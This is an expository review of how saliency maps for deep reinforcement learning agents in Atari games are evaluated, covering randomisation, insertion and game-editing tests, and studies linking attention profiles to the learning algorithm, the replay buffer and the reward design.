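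Retraining is particularly difficult for agents because there is no fixed set of images. The old network would have to produce a map at every step of the new agent's training, including for screens it had never seen. Training also varies from run to run, so each comparison would need several agents, and each takes days to train. Removing the same part of the screen throughout training is much easier, and Zahavy and colleagues proposed a simple version of this, in which an agent is trained without the score pixels.

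### The Atari benchmark

In their 2022 benchmark, Huber and colleagues applied the randomisation and insertion tests to their four Atari agents, using 1,000 states per game. The benchmark covers only perturbation methods, so it doesn't show whether the plain gradient, guided backpropagation or Grad-CAM would pass.

Occlusion, the simplest of the five methods, covers one small patch at a time and records how far the Q-value of the chosen action falls. The blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues records the change in all Q-values. RISE applies a thousand random masks and gives a pixel a high score if the Q-value tends to be high when the pixel is visible. LIME divides the screen into segments of similar pixels, blacks out many combinations of them and fits a linear model to the results. Huber and colleagues used LIME with three segmentation algorithms (Felzenszwalb, Quickshift and SLIC),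 so the five methods have seven variants.

The fifth method, SARFA, measures how much a change to the screen affects the preference for one action. It first converts the Q-values into probabilities with the softmax function. Δp is the fall in the probability of the chosen action when the screen changes from I to I′. A second quantity, K, measures whether the other actions kept their proportions:

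K = 1 / (1 + KL)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 if the probabilities of the other actions, rescaled to add up to 1, are the same before and after the change. The score combines the two:

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

This is the harmonic mean, which is high only if both K and Δp are high.

Suppose the Q-values in Ms Pac-Man are 1 for left, 1 for up and 3 for right, so the agent goes right. We can then compare three ways of scoring the same changes:

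| What is hidden | New Q-values (left, up, right) | Occlusion | Blurring formula | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pellets on the right | 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.62 |
| Score display | −1, −1, 1 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Ghost on the left | 3, 1, 3 | 0 | 2 | 0.44 |

Hiding the score display lowers every Q-value by 2 but doesn't change the agent's choice. SARFA gives the display 0, while the blurring formula ranks it first. Hiding the ghost makes left as attractive as right, but occlusion gives the ghost 0 because the Q-value of right doesn't change. In the real Ms Pac-Man maps that Huber and colleagues inspected, SARFA never marked the score display, while the other methods often did.

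### Results of the randomisation test

Huber and colleagues randomised the agents' networks from the output layer downwards. Most of the methods clearly depended on the learned weights, but the blurring method depended little on those of the output layer. To find out why, they tried replacing the blur with black, which made almost no difference, and measuring only the chosen action's Q-value, as occlusion does, which greatly increased the dependence.

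They suggested that the original formula measures a general disturbance across all actions. The algebra supports this. Let Δh be the change in the last hidden layer when part of the screen is blurred, and W the matrix of output weights. The blurring score is ½‖WΔh‖². With m actions and independent random weights of mean 0 and variance σ², the average score is ½mσ²‖Δh‖². A random output layer therefore gives high scores wherever blurring disturbs the hidden layer most, and a trained layer will often do the same. The change in a single action's output is a weighted sum of the entries in Δh, which can be positive or negative depending on the weights.

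LIME appeared to fail on the similarity measure that compares edges. Huber and colleagues attributed this mainly to LIME's segments, which have the same borders before and after randomisation. This shows why using more than one measure of similarity is useful.

### Results of the insertion test

Huber and colleagues revealed 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the screen. They tested maps of the state value by measuring the Q-value, and maps of the advantage by measuring the Q-value minus its mean over all actions. They ran each test once with the hidden pixels replaced by black and once with them replaced by random noise. They divided the Q-values by the value for the full screen so that unusual states would not dominate the average.

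The table gives the highest-scoring variant in each case, with the score of a random map in brackets.

| Game | Q-value, black | Q-value, noise | Advantage, black | Advantage, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms Pac-Man | Occlusion 3.08 (0.53) | RISE 1.10 (0.85) | SARFA 1.70 (0.06) | RISE −0.01 (−0.22) |
| Breakout | LIME, Felzenszwalb 7.48 (2.13) | LIME, Quickshift −0.48 (−2.21) | LIME, SLIC 0.71 (0.07) | RISE 0.85 (−0.76) |
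| Frostbite | Occlusion 5.65 (0.51) | RISE 0.92 (0.88) | SARFA 1.22 (0.16) | Blurring 0.38 (0.40) |
| Space Invaders | LIME, SLIC 1.11 (0.56) | RISE −0.39 (−1.10) | SARFA 0.59 (0.13) | LIME, Felzenszwalb and SLIC 0.87 (0.89) |

Random maps beat all seven variants in two cases, Frostbite and Space Invaders, both for the advantage with noise replacement. The margins are so small that both results are effectively ties, but a tie with random maps is still a poor result for the methods. In Frostbite, the random maps led by 0.02, and their scores had a standard deviation of 1.2, which gives a standard error of about 0.04 across 1,000 independent states.

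Huber and colleagues improved these results by changing how the methods altered the screen, using grey patches for occlusion and blurring for SARFA. In Frostbite, these versions scored 0.66 and 0.73 for the advantage with noise replacement, well above the random maps, but they lost most of that lead when the test used black. In Ms Pac-Man, black occlusion scored 3.08 on the Q-value test with black replacement and 0.54 with noise. With grey occlusion, the scores were almost exactly reversed, at 0.32 with black replacement and 2.98 with noise. Each version scored below the random maps on one of the two tests.

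Many of the high scores also don't measure what the test's name suggests. Random maps score about 0.5 with black replacement in three games, which suggests that the area is an average over the whole curve. If so, a curve that rose immediately to the original Q-value and stayed there would score 1. Occlusion's 5.65 in Frostbite would then mean that partly revealed screens had, on average, more than five times the Q-value of the full screen. That score would show that the pixels ranked highly by the map raise the estimate, but not that they produce the agent's actual estimate.

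Breakout was the exception to the general pattern. LIME did best on three of the four tests there, and the SLIC version came first or second on all four. Breakout also had the most variable scores, with a standard deviation of 9.6 for the top score of 7.48. Huber and colleagues did not explain the exception. They chose their settings by comparing the insertion scores of 4,918 combinations on ten states picked to represent a run of Ms Pac-Man, and those settings may have suited Breakout less well. LIME may also benefit from the rows of bricks, which form large uniform segments.

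### Does the ranking carry over to another game?

If a method's usefulness were the same in every game, the variants should rank in the same order everywhere. We can check this with the Q-value scores for black replacement in Ms Pac-Man and Breakout:

| Variant | Ms Pac-Man score | Rank | Breakout score | Rank | Difference d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 3.08 | 1 | 3.16 | 5 | −4 | 16 |
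| LIME, Felzenszwalb | 2.83 | 2 | 7.48 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| LIME, Quickshift | 2.49 | 3 | 5.80 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| LIME, SLIC | 2.47 | 4 | 6.12 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| RISE | 1.01 | 5 | 3.39 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| SARFA | 0.83 | 6 | 1.97 | 7 | −1 | 1 |
| Blurring | 0.66 | 7 | 3.04 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 24. With n = 7 variants, Spearman's correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 144/336 ≈ 0.57

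A value of 1 means the two orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The rankings from the two games therefore agree moderately, and most of the disagreement comes from occlusion. With only seven variants, two random orders would agree at least this well about one time in ten. Three of the variants are versions of LIME and tend to rank close together, which makes the agreement look stronger.

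The same calculation for all pairs of games gives:

| | Breakout | Space Invaders | Frostbite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms Pac-Man | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.89 |
| Breakout | | 0.82 | 0.46 |
| Space Invaders | | | 0.75 |

The two highest correlations are between Ms Pac-Man and Frostbite and between Breakout and Space Invaders. According to Huber and colleagues, DQN plays the first pair badly and the second pair very well. The ranking may therefore depend on the agent's skill as well as the game. This is tentative, because there was only one agent per game and the correlations differ only slightly.

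The replacement value has a larger effect than the game. The correlation between the black and noise rankings for the Q-value is −0.79 in Ms Pac-Man, −0.71 in Space Invaders and −0.68 in Frostbite, so switching from black to noise largely reverses the order. Only Breakout has a positive correlation (0.57). A researcher who tested one game with black and another with noise could therefore mistake an effect of the test for a difference between environments.

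The same replacement may have different effects in different games. Black is close to the background colour in most Atari games, so it removes objects, but on a bright background it would add a dark shape.

The agreement is also weaker for the advantage. With black replacement, the correlation between Ms Pac-Man and Breakout is only about 0.14. Occlusion came second of seven in Ms Pac-Man and last in Breakout. The method that best explains an agent's choice of action in one game may explain it poorly in another.

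### Later evidence on replacement values

Research from 2025 and 2026 on other kinds of networks confirms that replacement remains a problem. Poolpol and colleagues ran deletion tests on a network that classifies breast scans. When they replaced parts of the scan with a value far darker than any in the data, the best method barely beat a random map, with an area of 0.346 against 0.355 (lower is better). When they tested the same maps with attention masking, which makes the network skip the removed parts altogether, the best method clearly beat the random map, with 0.336 against 0.512.

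They also emphasise that the ranking of the methods changed, but this evidence is weaker. The top two methods, Grad-CAM and one based on attention, differed by at most 0.010 in any of these tests, and their confidence intervals overlapped. The network was also right only 57% of the time.

Attention masking works only for transformers, so it can't be used on the convolutional networks of DQN agents. The test that used the darkest value in each scan is closer to black replacement in Atari. It gave 0.323 for the best method and 0.476 for a random map. A replacement value within the normal range was therefore much better than an extreme one, although this doesn't make a mostly black game screen a normal observation.

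Different faithfulness scores also often conflict, as Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) point out in *DeepFaith*. They wrote ten common scores, including insertion and deletion, in a shared notation and proved that one map can be the best on all ten. The proof assumes a map whose values, added up over any set of inputs, correctly rank the sets by how much removing them changes the output.

Such a map may not exist, even for the two-input network. Q_left is 1. Setting x₁ to 0 changes it by 1, setting x₂ to 0 changes it by 6, and setting both to 0 changes it by only 3, because the two effects partly cancel. The combined score of x₁ and x₂ would therefore have to be lower than the score of x₂ alone, which is impossible because Guo and colleagues require scores between 0 and 1. The same could happen in Ms Pac-Man if hiding a ghost raises the estimate and hiding the pellets lowers it. When two tests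 disagree about a map of such an agent, it may be because no single list of scores can describe how the network combines its inputs.

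## Changing the game to test what a map suggests

A map of Breakout that highlights a gap in the bricks suggests that the agent aims at gaps. We can test this by moving the gap. If the agent aims at gaps in general, a gap in a new place should matter just as much. Atrey, Clary and Jensen developed this approach in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (ICLR 2020). It checks whether a person has drawn the right conclusion from the map, whereas pixel-replacement tests check whether the map fits the network.

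### Turning a reading into a claim

Atrey and colleagues proposed stating every reading of a map in the same form:

{X} is salient ⟹ the agent has learned {R}, resulting in {B}

X is a set of things on the screen, R is what the network has supposedly learned to represent, and B is the behaviour that should follow. In the Breakout example, the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly complete tunnel and therefore moves the paddle to hit the ball towards it.

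The researcher then edits the game state, the internal record from which the game draws the screen. Some edits preserve the concept in the claim. For example, mirroring the screen moves a tunnel but leaves it a tunnel. Atrey and colleagues call an edit "fat-hand" if it changes more than the researcher intended, as when moving the player also changes which enemies are nearby. They class blurring a patch of the screen as a distortion because it changes only the pixels.

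In all three case studies, they measured the average saliency in a box around the object, but they measured behaviour, in the form of reward, in only one. The other two therefore show whether the map changed as the claim implies, but not whether the agent's play changed.

### How researchers had used the maps

Atrey and colleagues first surveyed 90 papers that cited gradient, perturbation, object or attention maps. Object maps show how the Q-value changes when a whole object is covered with the background colour, and attention maps come from network layers that weight parts of the screen. Eleven of the papers used maps to make a total of 46 claims about agents.

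| Kind of map | Claims | Claims that explain behaviour | Claims tested by experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 21 | 19 | 0 |
| Perturbation | 11 | 9 | 1 |
| Attention | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Object | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 46 | 40 | 3 |

Only 7% of the claims came with an experiment. Annasamy and Sycara ran two of the three experiments. Their maps suggested that a Ms Pac-Man agent had memorised positions, so they added a pellet next to a route it had followed in training. The agent kept to that route and left the pellet. They also turned the formation of invaders in Space Invaders upside down, and the agent kept shooting from the left, without success. In the third experiment, Rupprecht and colleagues suspected that a Seaquest agent had not learned to surface. They watched it play more games and found that it mostly died of suffocation.

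The 7% is a share of claims, and a single paper, by Yang and colleagues, made 17 of the 21 claims about gradient maps in the survey's list. Two of the eleven papers (18%) tested at least one claim. Both figures are low, and nobody had tested any of the gradient claims.

Atrey and colleagues also objected that some claims could not be tested, citing the statement by Zahavy and colleagues that a Seaquest agent had mistaken a diver for an enemy. This objection seems too strict. If the agent treats divers as enemies, it should shoot at a diver about as often as at an enemy in the same place, and a researcher could test this by swapping one for the other.

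In 2025, Beylier and colleagues wrote that researchers still typically make maps for one agent in a few states and interpret them by eye. They knew of only two studies that had moved towards systematic measurement.

### A tunnel in a different place

For the case studies, Atrey and colleagues trained agents with A2C, a variant of A3C, for 40 million steps. They chose a Breakout frame in which the map strongly highlighted the tunnel, and shifted the bricks sideways. The highlight weakened when the bricks moved left and strengthened when they moved right. Because the paddle was on the right, they also tried moving the ball and paddle to the far left, but the saliency did not become a mirror image of the original. When they mirrored the bricks, ball and paddle together, the tunnel was not strongly highlighted in its new position. They concluded that the saliency depended heavily on location.

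Shifting only the bricks is a weak test, because it also changes the distance between the ball and the tunnel. Mirroring everything is fairer, since Breakout should play the same way when mirrored. The evidence consists of example maps and curves. Atrey and colleagues reported separate results for the three kinds of map only in their other game, Amidar, so we don't know how the plain gradient did in Breakout.

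The result is evidence against the explanation, but the map may still be faithful. If an agent responds to tunnels on only one side of the screen, a faithful map should highlight tunnels on only that side.

A test of behaviour supports the same conclusion. Tosch, Clary and colleagues (2019) ran it in *Toybox*, the paper that introduced the editable games Atrey and colleagues used. For each brick in Breakout, they removed every other brick in its column, leaving a tunnel one brick short of completion. They then counted the steps until a PPO agent broke the last brick. An agent that aimed at tunnels should do about equally well on the left and the right. This agent cleared one central column very quickly and the column to its left a little more slowly, while most of the other bricks took about equally long. It hit the ball to predictable places however the bricks were arranged. However, this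 was a different agent, trained with a different algorithm.

### The score display in Amidar

In Amidar, the player walks along a grid of passages, earns points for each segment it crosses for the first time, and dies if it touches one of five enemies. The maps often highlighted the score display as strongly as the player. Because the game is deterministic, Atrey and colleagues considered the claim that the agent used the score to guide its route, which would be a case of the memorised play described earlier.

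*Exploratory Not Explanatory* tested four edits to the displayed score. It measured the accumulated reward and the saliency in a 25-by-15-pixel box around the score over the first 1,000 steps of a game, averaged over 50 samples. Every edit changed the reward compared with the unedited game, usually because the agent died early, but hardly changed the saliency. The table gives the paper's correlations between the change in reward and the change in saliency.

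| Edit to the score | Object map | Perturbation map | Plain gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | −0.10 | 0.149 |
| Random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | −0.02 | 0.281 |
| One value from 0 to 200 for the whole game | 0.041 | −0.02 | 0.286 |
| Starts at 3,000 and falls by 1 to 20 per step | 0.119 | −0.09 | 0.261 |

These correlations are all weak. The highest, 0.286 for the plain gradient, accounts for only about 8% of the variation. Atrey and colleagues wrote that the object-map correlations were insignificant for all edits but one, but by their own p-values, only the correlation for the fixed score was insignificant. All four gradient correlations were significant too. Significance means little here, because the p-values match a calculation that treats 1,000 consecutive steps as independent. The researchers also set the saliency to 0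 after a death, so early deaths alone could have produced some correlation.

Atrey and colleagues correctly concluded that saliency does not determine behaviour, but a faithful map can still fail their test. Suppose the Q-value of going right is 3x, where x is the displayed score, and the Q-value of going left is always 6. Changing the score from 1 to 5 makes the agent go right instead of left, but the map doesn't change, because the gradient for going right is 3 at both scores.

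The result therefore supports the maps more than it first appears to, because they highlighted a display that no human player needs, and editing that display did change how well the agent played. Atrey and colleagues' explanation is doubtful. They linked the loss of performance to the two irregular edits, the resets and the random numbers. But a score frozen for the whole game would be just as useless as a guide to the route, so it should have been just as harmful.

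### Enemies near and far

Atrey and colleagues thought, from watching the maps, that enemies near the player were more salient. This suggested that the agent had learned to identify and avoid nearby enemies. They checked this in 1,000 frames of ordinary play, and then moved salient enemies closer to the player or further away. The table shows the range of correlations between distance and saliency across the five enemies. A negative value means that closer enemies were more salient.

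| Kind of map | Ordinary play | After moving the enemies |
|---|---|---|
| Object | −0.298 to 0.119 | −0.063 to 0.039 |
| Perturbation | −0.320 to −0.191 | −0.126 to 0.132 |
| Plain gradient | −0.145 to −0.055 | 0 for every enemy |

The −0.298 is probably a misprint for −0.030, which would fit the p-value of 0.35 beside it. In the perturbation maps, each of the five enemies was slightly more salient when it was closer, so the impression had some basis. But the pattern mostly disappeared when the researchers moved the enemies themselves, which they could not have learned from observation alone. Something else that varied with distance, such as position on the board, may have caused the pattern.

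The plain gradient's results are hard to interpret because the slopes, correlations and p-values are all exactly 0, and a correlation of 0 should have a p-value of 1. The recorded saliency may not have varied at all, perhaps because of a measurement fault, so this result shouldn't count against gradient maps.

The study didn't measure whether the agent avoided enemies, but Tosch and colleagues measured this in another A2C agent. They replaced the original game's enemies, which follow a fixed timetable, with enemies that followed a simple movement rule, turned at random or chased the player. When the enemies started close by and the agent could not use the jump button, it died quickly in every version except the one with the timetable. The researchers suggested that agents had memorised the enemies' paths more than they had learned to avoid enemies. Such an agent would have little reason to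 respond to its distance from enemies, so a map that shows no effect of distance could be correct.

### Why a highlighted object may not change behaviour

If a researcher edits a highlighted object and the agent plays on as before, the map may still be faithful, because the object may affect the value estimate but not the choice of action. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019), which introduced SARFA, gives an example from chess. The program Stockfish moves a bishop to trap Black's rook and queen. White's queen has no part in this plan, but a value map highlights it because removing it changes the value of every move by about the same amount. To test a value map, a researcher should therefore check whether the edit changes the value estimate.

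An object may also duplicate information available elsewhere. Suppose the score for moving up is x₁ + x₂, where x₁ comes from the ball and x₂ from the opponent's paddle. The score for staying still is always 0.5. If both inputs are 1, the gradient highlights both equally. Hiding either one leaves a score of 1, so the agent still moves up. Only hiding both changes its choice. A researcher who edited one object at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

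In Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the height of the ball, so the two objects give an agent much the same information. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), Delfosse and colleagues found that maps of DQN agents marked the ball and both paddles, which suggested a sensible way to play. But when they hid the opponent, an agent that had easily beaten it could no longer return the ball, although the ball was still visible. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), by Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, such agents use the opponent's paddle to estimate the height of the ball. The maps marked the paddle but did not show that the agent needed it to find the ball.

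Finally, an object may matter only in rare states. A Seaquest agent might respond to the oxygen gauge only when the gauge is nearly empty. Editing the gauge at other times would not change the agent's behaviour, and the effect on the few steps that matter could be lost in an average over whole games. In an editable game, the researcher can start with the gauge almost empty and see whether the agent surfaces.

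The shields in Space Invaders may be a similar case. Greydanus and colleagues noticed that their maps highlighted the area above the agent's ship, and suggested that the agent might be checking whether it was protected. When Tosch and colleagues removed two of the three shields, and then all three, their agent's preferred positions did not change. But even random actions scored fairly well in their version of the game, so the agent may rarely have needed shelter.

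### What the environment has to allow

These tests need a game whose state a researcher can edit. Toybox lets a researcher pause a game at any point, export its state, change it and resume, but it includes only Breakout, Amidar and Space Invaders. According to *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, most experiments on saliency maps used the standard Atari games, whose source code is not public. *HackAtari* (2024) doesn't need the source code, because it changes the console's memory while a game runs. By 2025 it offered more than 224 variations across over 33 games. But a game constantly overwrites some memory cells, so not every edit lasts.

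The altered state must also make sense under the game's rules. Moving an Amidar enemy that follows a timetable has no lasting effect, because one step later it jumps to the next place on its timetable. Removing a chess piece can change which moves are legal, so Puri and colleagues compared only moves that were legal both before and after. If the agent sees four stacked frames and a researcher moves the ball only in the latest one, the ball appears to jump across the screen. Atrey and colleagues warn that repeated edits would not work well on agents with a memory.

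The researcher must also be able to identify the object and change it without changing anything else. This is easy for the ball in Pong. It is harder for the simulated arm, because the joint angles and the camera image describe the same posture, and changing only one produces a combination that could not occur. The tests are therefore easiest to run in simple games, where a viewer can already guess most of what matters.

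A researcher who can't edit the game can still paint the shifted bricks into the agent's input, which is enough to produce a new map. But the game itself keeps the old bricks, so the ball would bounce off bricks that the agent can't see.

### States the agent has never seen

An edited state may be unlike anything in the agent's training, and the agent may play badly for that reason alone. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) trained DQN agents on an editable version of Amidar, then filled in a single segment before the game began. This left the agent with less to do, but its reward fell to about a tenth of what it had been. After edits of this kind, agents often stood still until they died. They did worst in states whose representations in the network were least like those of training states. Unfamiliar states could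 also explain the lower rewards after the edits to Amidar's score.

If the network's outputs did not depend on the score display at all, no score could change the agent's play. The edits therefore show that the display has some influence, but it might matter only at unfamiliar values. For example, a hidden unit that computes ReLU(x − 200) is inactive for every score up to 200 and strongly active at 3,000. It would disrupt play under the falling score even if it had never affected play in a normal game.

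The best reply is to choose edits that keep each screen familiar. Blüml and colleagues describe a version of Pong in which the opponent's paddle stops moving whenever the ball travels towards the agent. Each frame still contains every object and looks ordinary, but the paddle's position no longer indicates the height of the ball. They report that agents played worse when the opponent's behaviour changed, as they did when it was hidden. This is much better evidence that the agents relied on the paddle than hiding it alone would provide. For Amidar, a similar edit would replace the displayed score with one from another moment in the agent's own games.

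Witty and colleagues also used states that the game can reach but the agent normally doesn't. They took these from games played by humans and other agents, or produced them by having the agent make 10 or 20 random moves. Such states are certainly valid, but they differ from familiar ones in many ways at once, so they can't show which object caused a failure.

Another check is to train a new agent on the edited game. Witty and colleagues' new agents earned 90% of the normal reward when the player started in random places and 77% when some segments were already filled. The original agent did worst under these two edits, so it did not fail because the edits made the game unplayable. But when they removed enemies, the new agent earned only 14%, so a low score under that edit would be weak evidence about the original agent.

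Making the game easier is a less convincing reply. Blüml and colleagues compared agents with people on altered versions of 15 games, most of them simplified. People improved in 13 of them, while even IMPALA, the deep agent that coped best, lost more than half its performance in 10. This shows that the altered games were not too hard, but the agents could have failed because the screens were unfamiliar rather than because they had relied on the wrong objects. People bring far more experience to a new screen.

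How much the objection matters depends on the claim. If the claim is that an agent has learned to aim at tunnels in general, failure on an unfamiliar tunnel is evidence against it. The claim that an agent used one tunnel in one game is narrower, and a test on a mirrored screen can't refute it. The objection is also weaker when an edit doesn't change the agent's behaviour. When the shields were removed from Space Invaders, the agent kept to the same positions, even though the unfamiliar screen could have disturbed it.

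## Environments built to isolate one factor

Editing a game can show that a trained agent depends on an object, but not what in its training led to that. To find out, a researcher has to train many agents under conditions that differ in one respect and compare their maps. Beylier and colleagues did this in a study that first appeared in November 2025 and was published in Transactions on Machine Learning Research in 2026. They varied the learning algorithm in four Atari games, the reward in a custom version of Pong, and the position of the buttons in a task for the simulated arm.

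### From many maps to one profile

Nobody can compare the maps of hundreds of agents by eye, so the researchers reduced each agent's maps to an attention profile. With LRP, their main method, the score of an object o is

h(o) = (1/|X|) Σₓ Σₖ rₖ(x) Σₚ Rₚᵏ(x)

As before, X is the set of frames and p runs over the object's pixels. The index k runs over the hidden units that account for 90% of the output's relevance, rₖ(x) is the relevance of unit k, and Rₚᵏ(x) is the relevance of pixel p to that unit. An object's share is h(o) divided by the total for all labelled objects. Unlabelled pixels count as background and are excluded.

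If three hidden units have relevances of 5, 4 and 1 for a single Breakout frame, the first two account for 90% of the total, so the calculation excludes the third.

| | Unit with relevance 5 | Unit with relevance 4 | Weighted sum | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 0.5 | 0.1 | 2.9 | 40% |
| Paddle | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 13% |
| Bricks | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3.4 | 47% |
| Background | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.8 | not counted |

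An earlier version of the method, in *Revealing the Learning Process in Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Attention-Oriented Metrics* (Beylier, Hofmann and Scherf, 2024), averaged the relevance over an object's pixels instead of adding it up. If the ball covers 6 pixels, the paddle 20 and the bricks 600, the averages are about 0.48, 0.045 and 0.006, and averaging raises the ball's share from 40% to 91%. Both versions are legitimate, since summing measures the whole object and averaging measures a typical pixel. The difference between them is another reason to compare shares only between agents that see the same objects.

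Repeating the calculation during training shows how the profile develops. The researchers used the same frames each time, so any change had to come from the network. When they collected new frames at each point instead, the final profiles and the general course of training were similar. They also tried 3,072 combinations of the number of frames (5 to 200) and the share of relevance that the selected units had to cover (10% to 100%). The pattern of the profiles held even with few frames.

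### Four algorithms, the same games

For the Atari experiment, Beylier and colleagues used Breakout, Pong, Space Invaders and Ms Pac-Man. In each game they trained ten agents with each of four algorithms: A2C, PPO, DQN and QR-DQN. QR-DQN is a variant of DQN that estimates the spread of possible returns for each action as well as their average. All the agents had the same three convolutional layers and a hidden layer of 512 units.

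In Breakout, the shares of the bricks and the score display at first fell with all four algorithms, and those of the ball and paddle rose, before the agents' scores had noticeably improved. The bricks' share later climbed back to about 60% in the DQN and QR-DQN agents but stayed at about 20% in the A2C and PPO agents. DQN levelled off at around 200 points and the other three at around 400. Since QR-DQN played as well as A2C and PPO, poor play can't explain the bricks' higher share.

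The researchers then changed the colour of the bricks. The DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward, but the A2C and PPO agents played almost as before. Changing the colour of the score display or the wall, which had small shares, did not measurably affect any of the four agents.

This is some of the best evidence that saliency can reveal a weakness in an agent. The profiles separated the algorithms that would fail from those that would not, and the two other colour changes served as controls. Unfamiliarity alone is unlikely to explain the failures, because the new bricks were equally unfamiliar to all four algorithms and only two failed. However, the experiment tested only one kind of edit in one game.

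Differences between algorithms were not confined to Breakout. To measure them, the researchers calculated the distance between the profiles of every pair of agents in a game and ranked the pairs from closest to furthest. They then applied a test called ANOSIM, whose statistic is

R = (mean rank of pairs from different groups − mean rank of pairs from the same group) / (M/2)

M is the number of pairs. Forty agents form 780 pairs, of which 180 share an algorithm. If all 180 are closer than any of the other 600, the mean ranks are 90.5 and 480.5, and R is 390/390 = 1. If the algorithm makes no difference, R is about 0. R was 0.80 in Pong, 0.88 in Space Invaders, 0.90 in Breakout and 0.93 in Ms Pac-Man. The p-value was 0.01 in every game, the lowest value possible with the 99 random regroupings used in the test.

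These values matter for any comparison between games. If a researcher maps a DQN agent in Breakout and an A2C agent in Seaquest, the maps may differ because of the algorithm, even if the method works equally well in both games.

The algorithms differed in more than their learning rules, though. Each used the settings that usually go with its learning rule, so the PPO agents had a discount factor of 0.98 and the others 0.99, and learning rates differed too. The networks also had different outputs. A Q-value depends on how many bricks remain, whereas a policy only has to choose a move, so bricks should matter more in a map of a Q-value than in a map of a policy, whatever the learning rule.

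This last explanation is probably insufficient. In the A2C and PPO agents, the same hidden layer feeds both the policy and the state value, so learning the value should make that layer respond to bricks too. The researchers computed their gradient maps from that layer rather than from the actions, and the maps still showed the contrast between the algorithms.

### The replay buffer

In a revised version of the study, Beylier and colleagues looked for a cause. DQN and QR-DQN store past steps of play in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it, while A2C and PPO train only on recent play. The researchers suspected that the buffer strengthens the network's response to rare but informative events, such as particular patterns of bricks, by repeating them.

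Agents were trained with replay buffers of 100, 1,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 steps. In DQN, the bricks' share was about 60% with the two larger buffers and about 25% with the two smaller ones, which is close to A2C and PPO. DQN agents with small buffers also coped better with changed bricks than large-buffer agents that played about equally well. The effect was weaker in QR-DQN, so something else must contribute there.

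This experiment isolates a cause better than the comparison of four algorithms, because it changes a single setting within one of them. It also shows that a network can predict Q-values without the bricks having a large share. However, each average covers only three agents, and the proposed mechanism is untested. A large buffer repeats rare events, but it also holds older play from a weaker version of the agent, with the bricks in different arrangements. Keeping the buffer large and changing only how often training draws the rare events could separate these two effects.

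An earlier study, *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), tracked the LRP maps of a DQN agent as it learned to aim for the tunnel in Breakout, and linked the agent's strategy to the size of its replay memory and the depth of its network.

### Three versions of Pong

Researchers have little control over rewards in Atari games, so Beylier and colleagues wrote their own Pong. The first ball scores as in ordinary Pong in all three versions, which differ only in the second ball.

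| Version | Reward for the second ball | At the opponent's paddle, the second ball |
|---|---|---|
| Single ball | There is no second ball | – |
| Distractor | None | Bounces back |
| Dual | +1 for each hit by the agent, −1 for each miss | Passes through |

They trained 50 A2C agents on each version and followed ten of each through training. Each time, saliency moved from the displayed scores to the balls, then to the opponent's paddle and finally to the agent's own paddle. The share of saliency on the agent's paddle rose late, at about the time the agent began to play better.

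In the final profiles, the first ball had the larger share in the distractor game, and the second ball did in the dual game. The groups hardly overlapped (R = 0.97). R depends only on the ranks of the distances, so it measures how consistent the difference was, not how large. It can be close to 1 even if every dual agent only slightly favours the second ball and every distractor agent only slightly favours the first. In 2024, using the per-pixel average, Beylier and colleagues had described the dual agents' preference for the second ball as slight.

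The researchers attribute the difference to the reward, but the table shows that the second ball also moves differently. In the dual game it passes through the opponent's paddle, so the agent has to predict a different path. The effect may be small, because the opponent always follows the height of the first ball, and in the distractor game the second ball would hit the opponent's paddle only when the two balls were at similar heights. Letting the second ball pass through the paddle in both games would better isolate the effect of the reward.

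The reward also changed in more than one way. In the dual game, the second ball gives a reward at every hit, while the first gives one only when a rally ends. The shift towards the second ball could therefore be a response to more frequent reward as well as to the ball now giving any reward at all.

### From the profile to the agent's choices

The researchers checked the profiles with the ball-choice test described earlier. In its 100 trajectories, both balls reach the agent's side at the same time, further apart than the paddle's length. Agents mostly hit the ball with the larger share. This link is convincing between versions, but the agents clustered by version, which would produce a link even if the profiles gave no information about how distractor agents differ from one another.

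They also trained 20 new agents per version with the colours of the two balls exchanged, and the preferences stayed with the role of the ball. This rules out a simple preference for one colour. However, the network receives grey frames, and the standard conversion turns the first ball's colour (236, 236, 236) into a grey level of 236 and the second ball's yellow (255, 255, 0) into about 226. The swap therefore changed each ball's brightness by only about 4% of the full range, and gives little evidence of how a large difference in brightness would affect the preferences.

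The dual agents' profiles gave the displayed scores more weight than the other versions' profiles did. In a 2024 experiment, Beylier and colleagues therefore repeated the ball-choice test for all 50 dual agents with every combination of 21 opponent scores and 41 agent scores, using the same 100 trajectories each time. The scores affected which ball the agents hit. One group of agents mostly chose the first ball until their own score approached 40 (the game ends at 41), and then tended to choose the second. In another group, the choice depended on whether the opponent had more or fewer than 10 points.

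The displayed score influenced the agents' choices here, so it would have been a mistake to dismiss the saliency on it as noise. The evidence is stronger than in Amidar, where edits to the score often led to an early death, because here only the displayed numbers changed and the outcome was a simple choice. It doesn't show how strong the influence was, since the researchers rescaled each agent's results before comparing them.

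### Camera and body sensors

For the simulated arm, Beylier and colleagues treated the camera image and the readings from the body as two input channels, each counted as one object. LRP suits this comparison because it divides the output's relevance between the channels before spreading each part over the individual inputs. A gradient profile instead adds up absolute slopes, so a camera with thousands of pixels could get a large total from noise alone.

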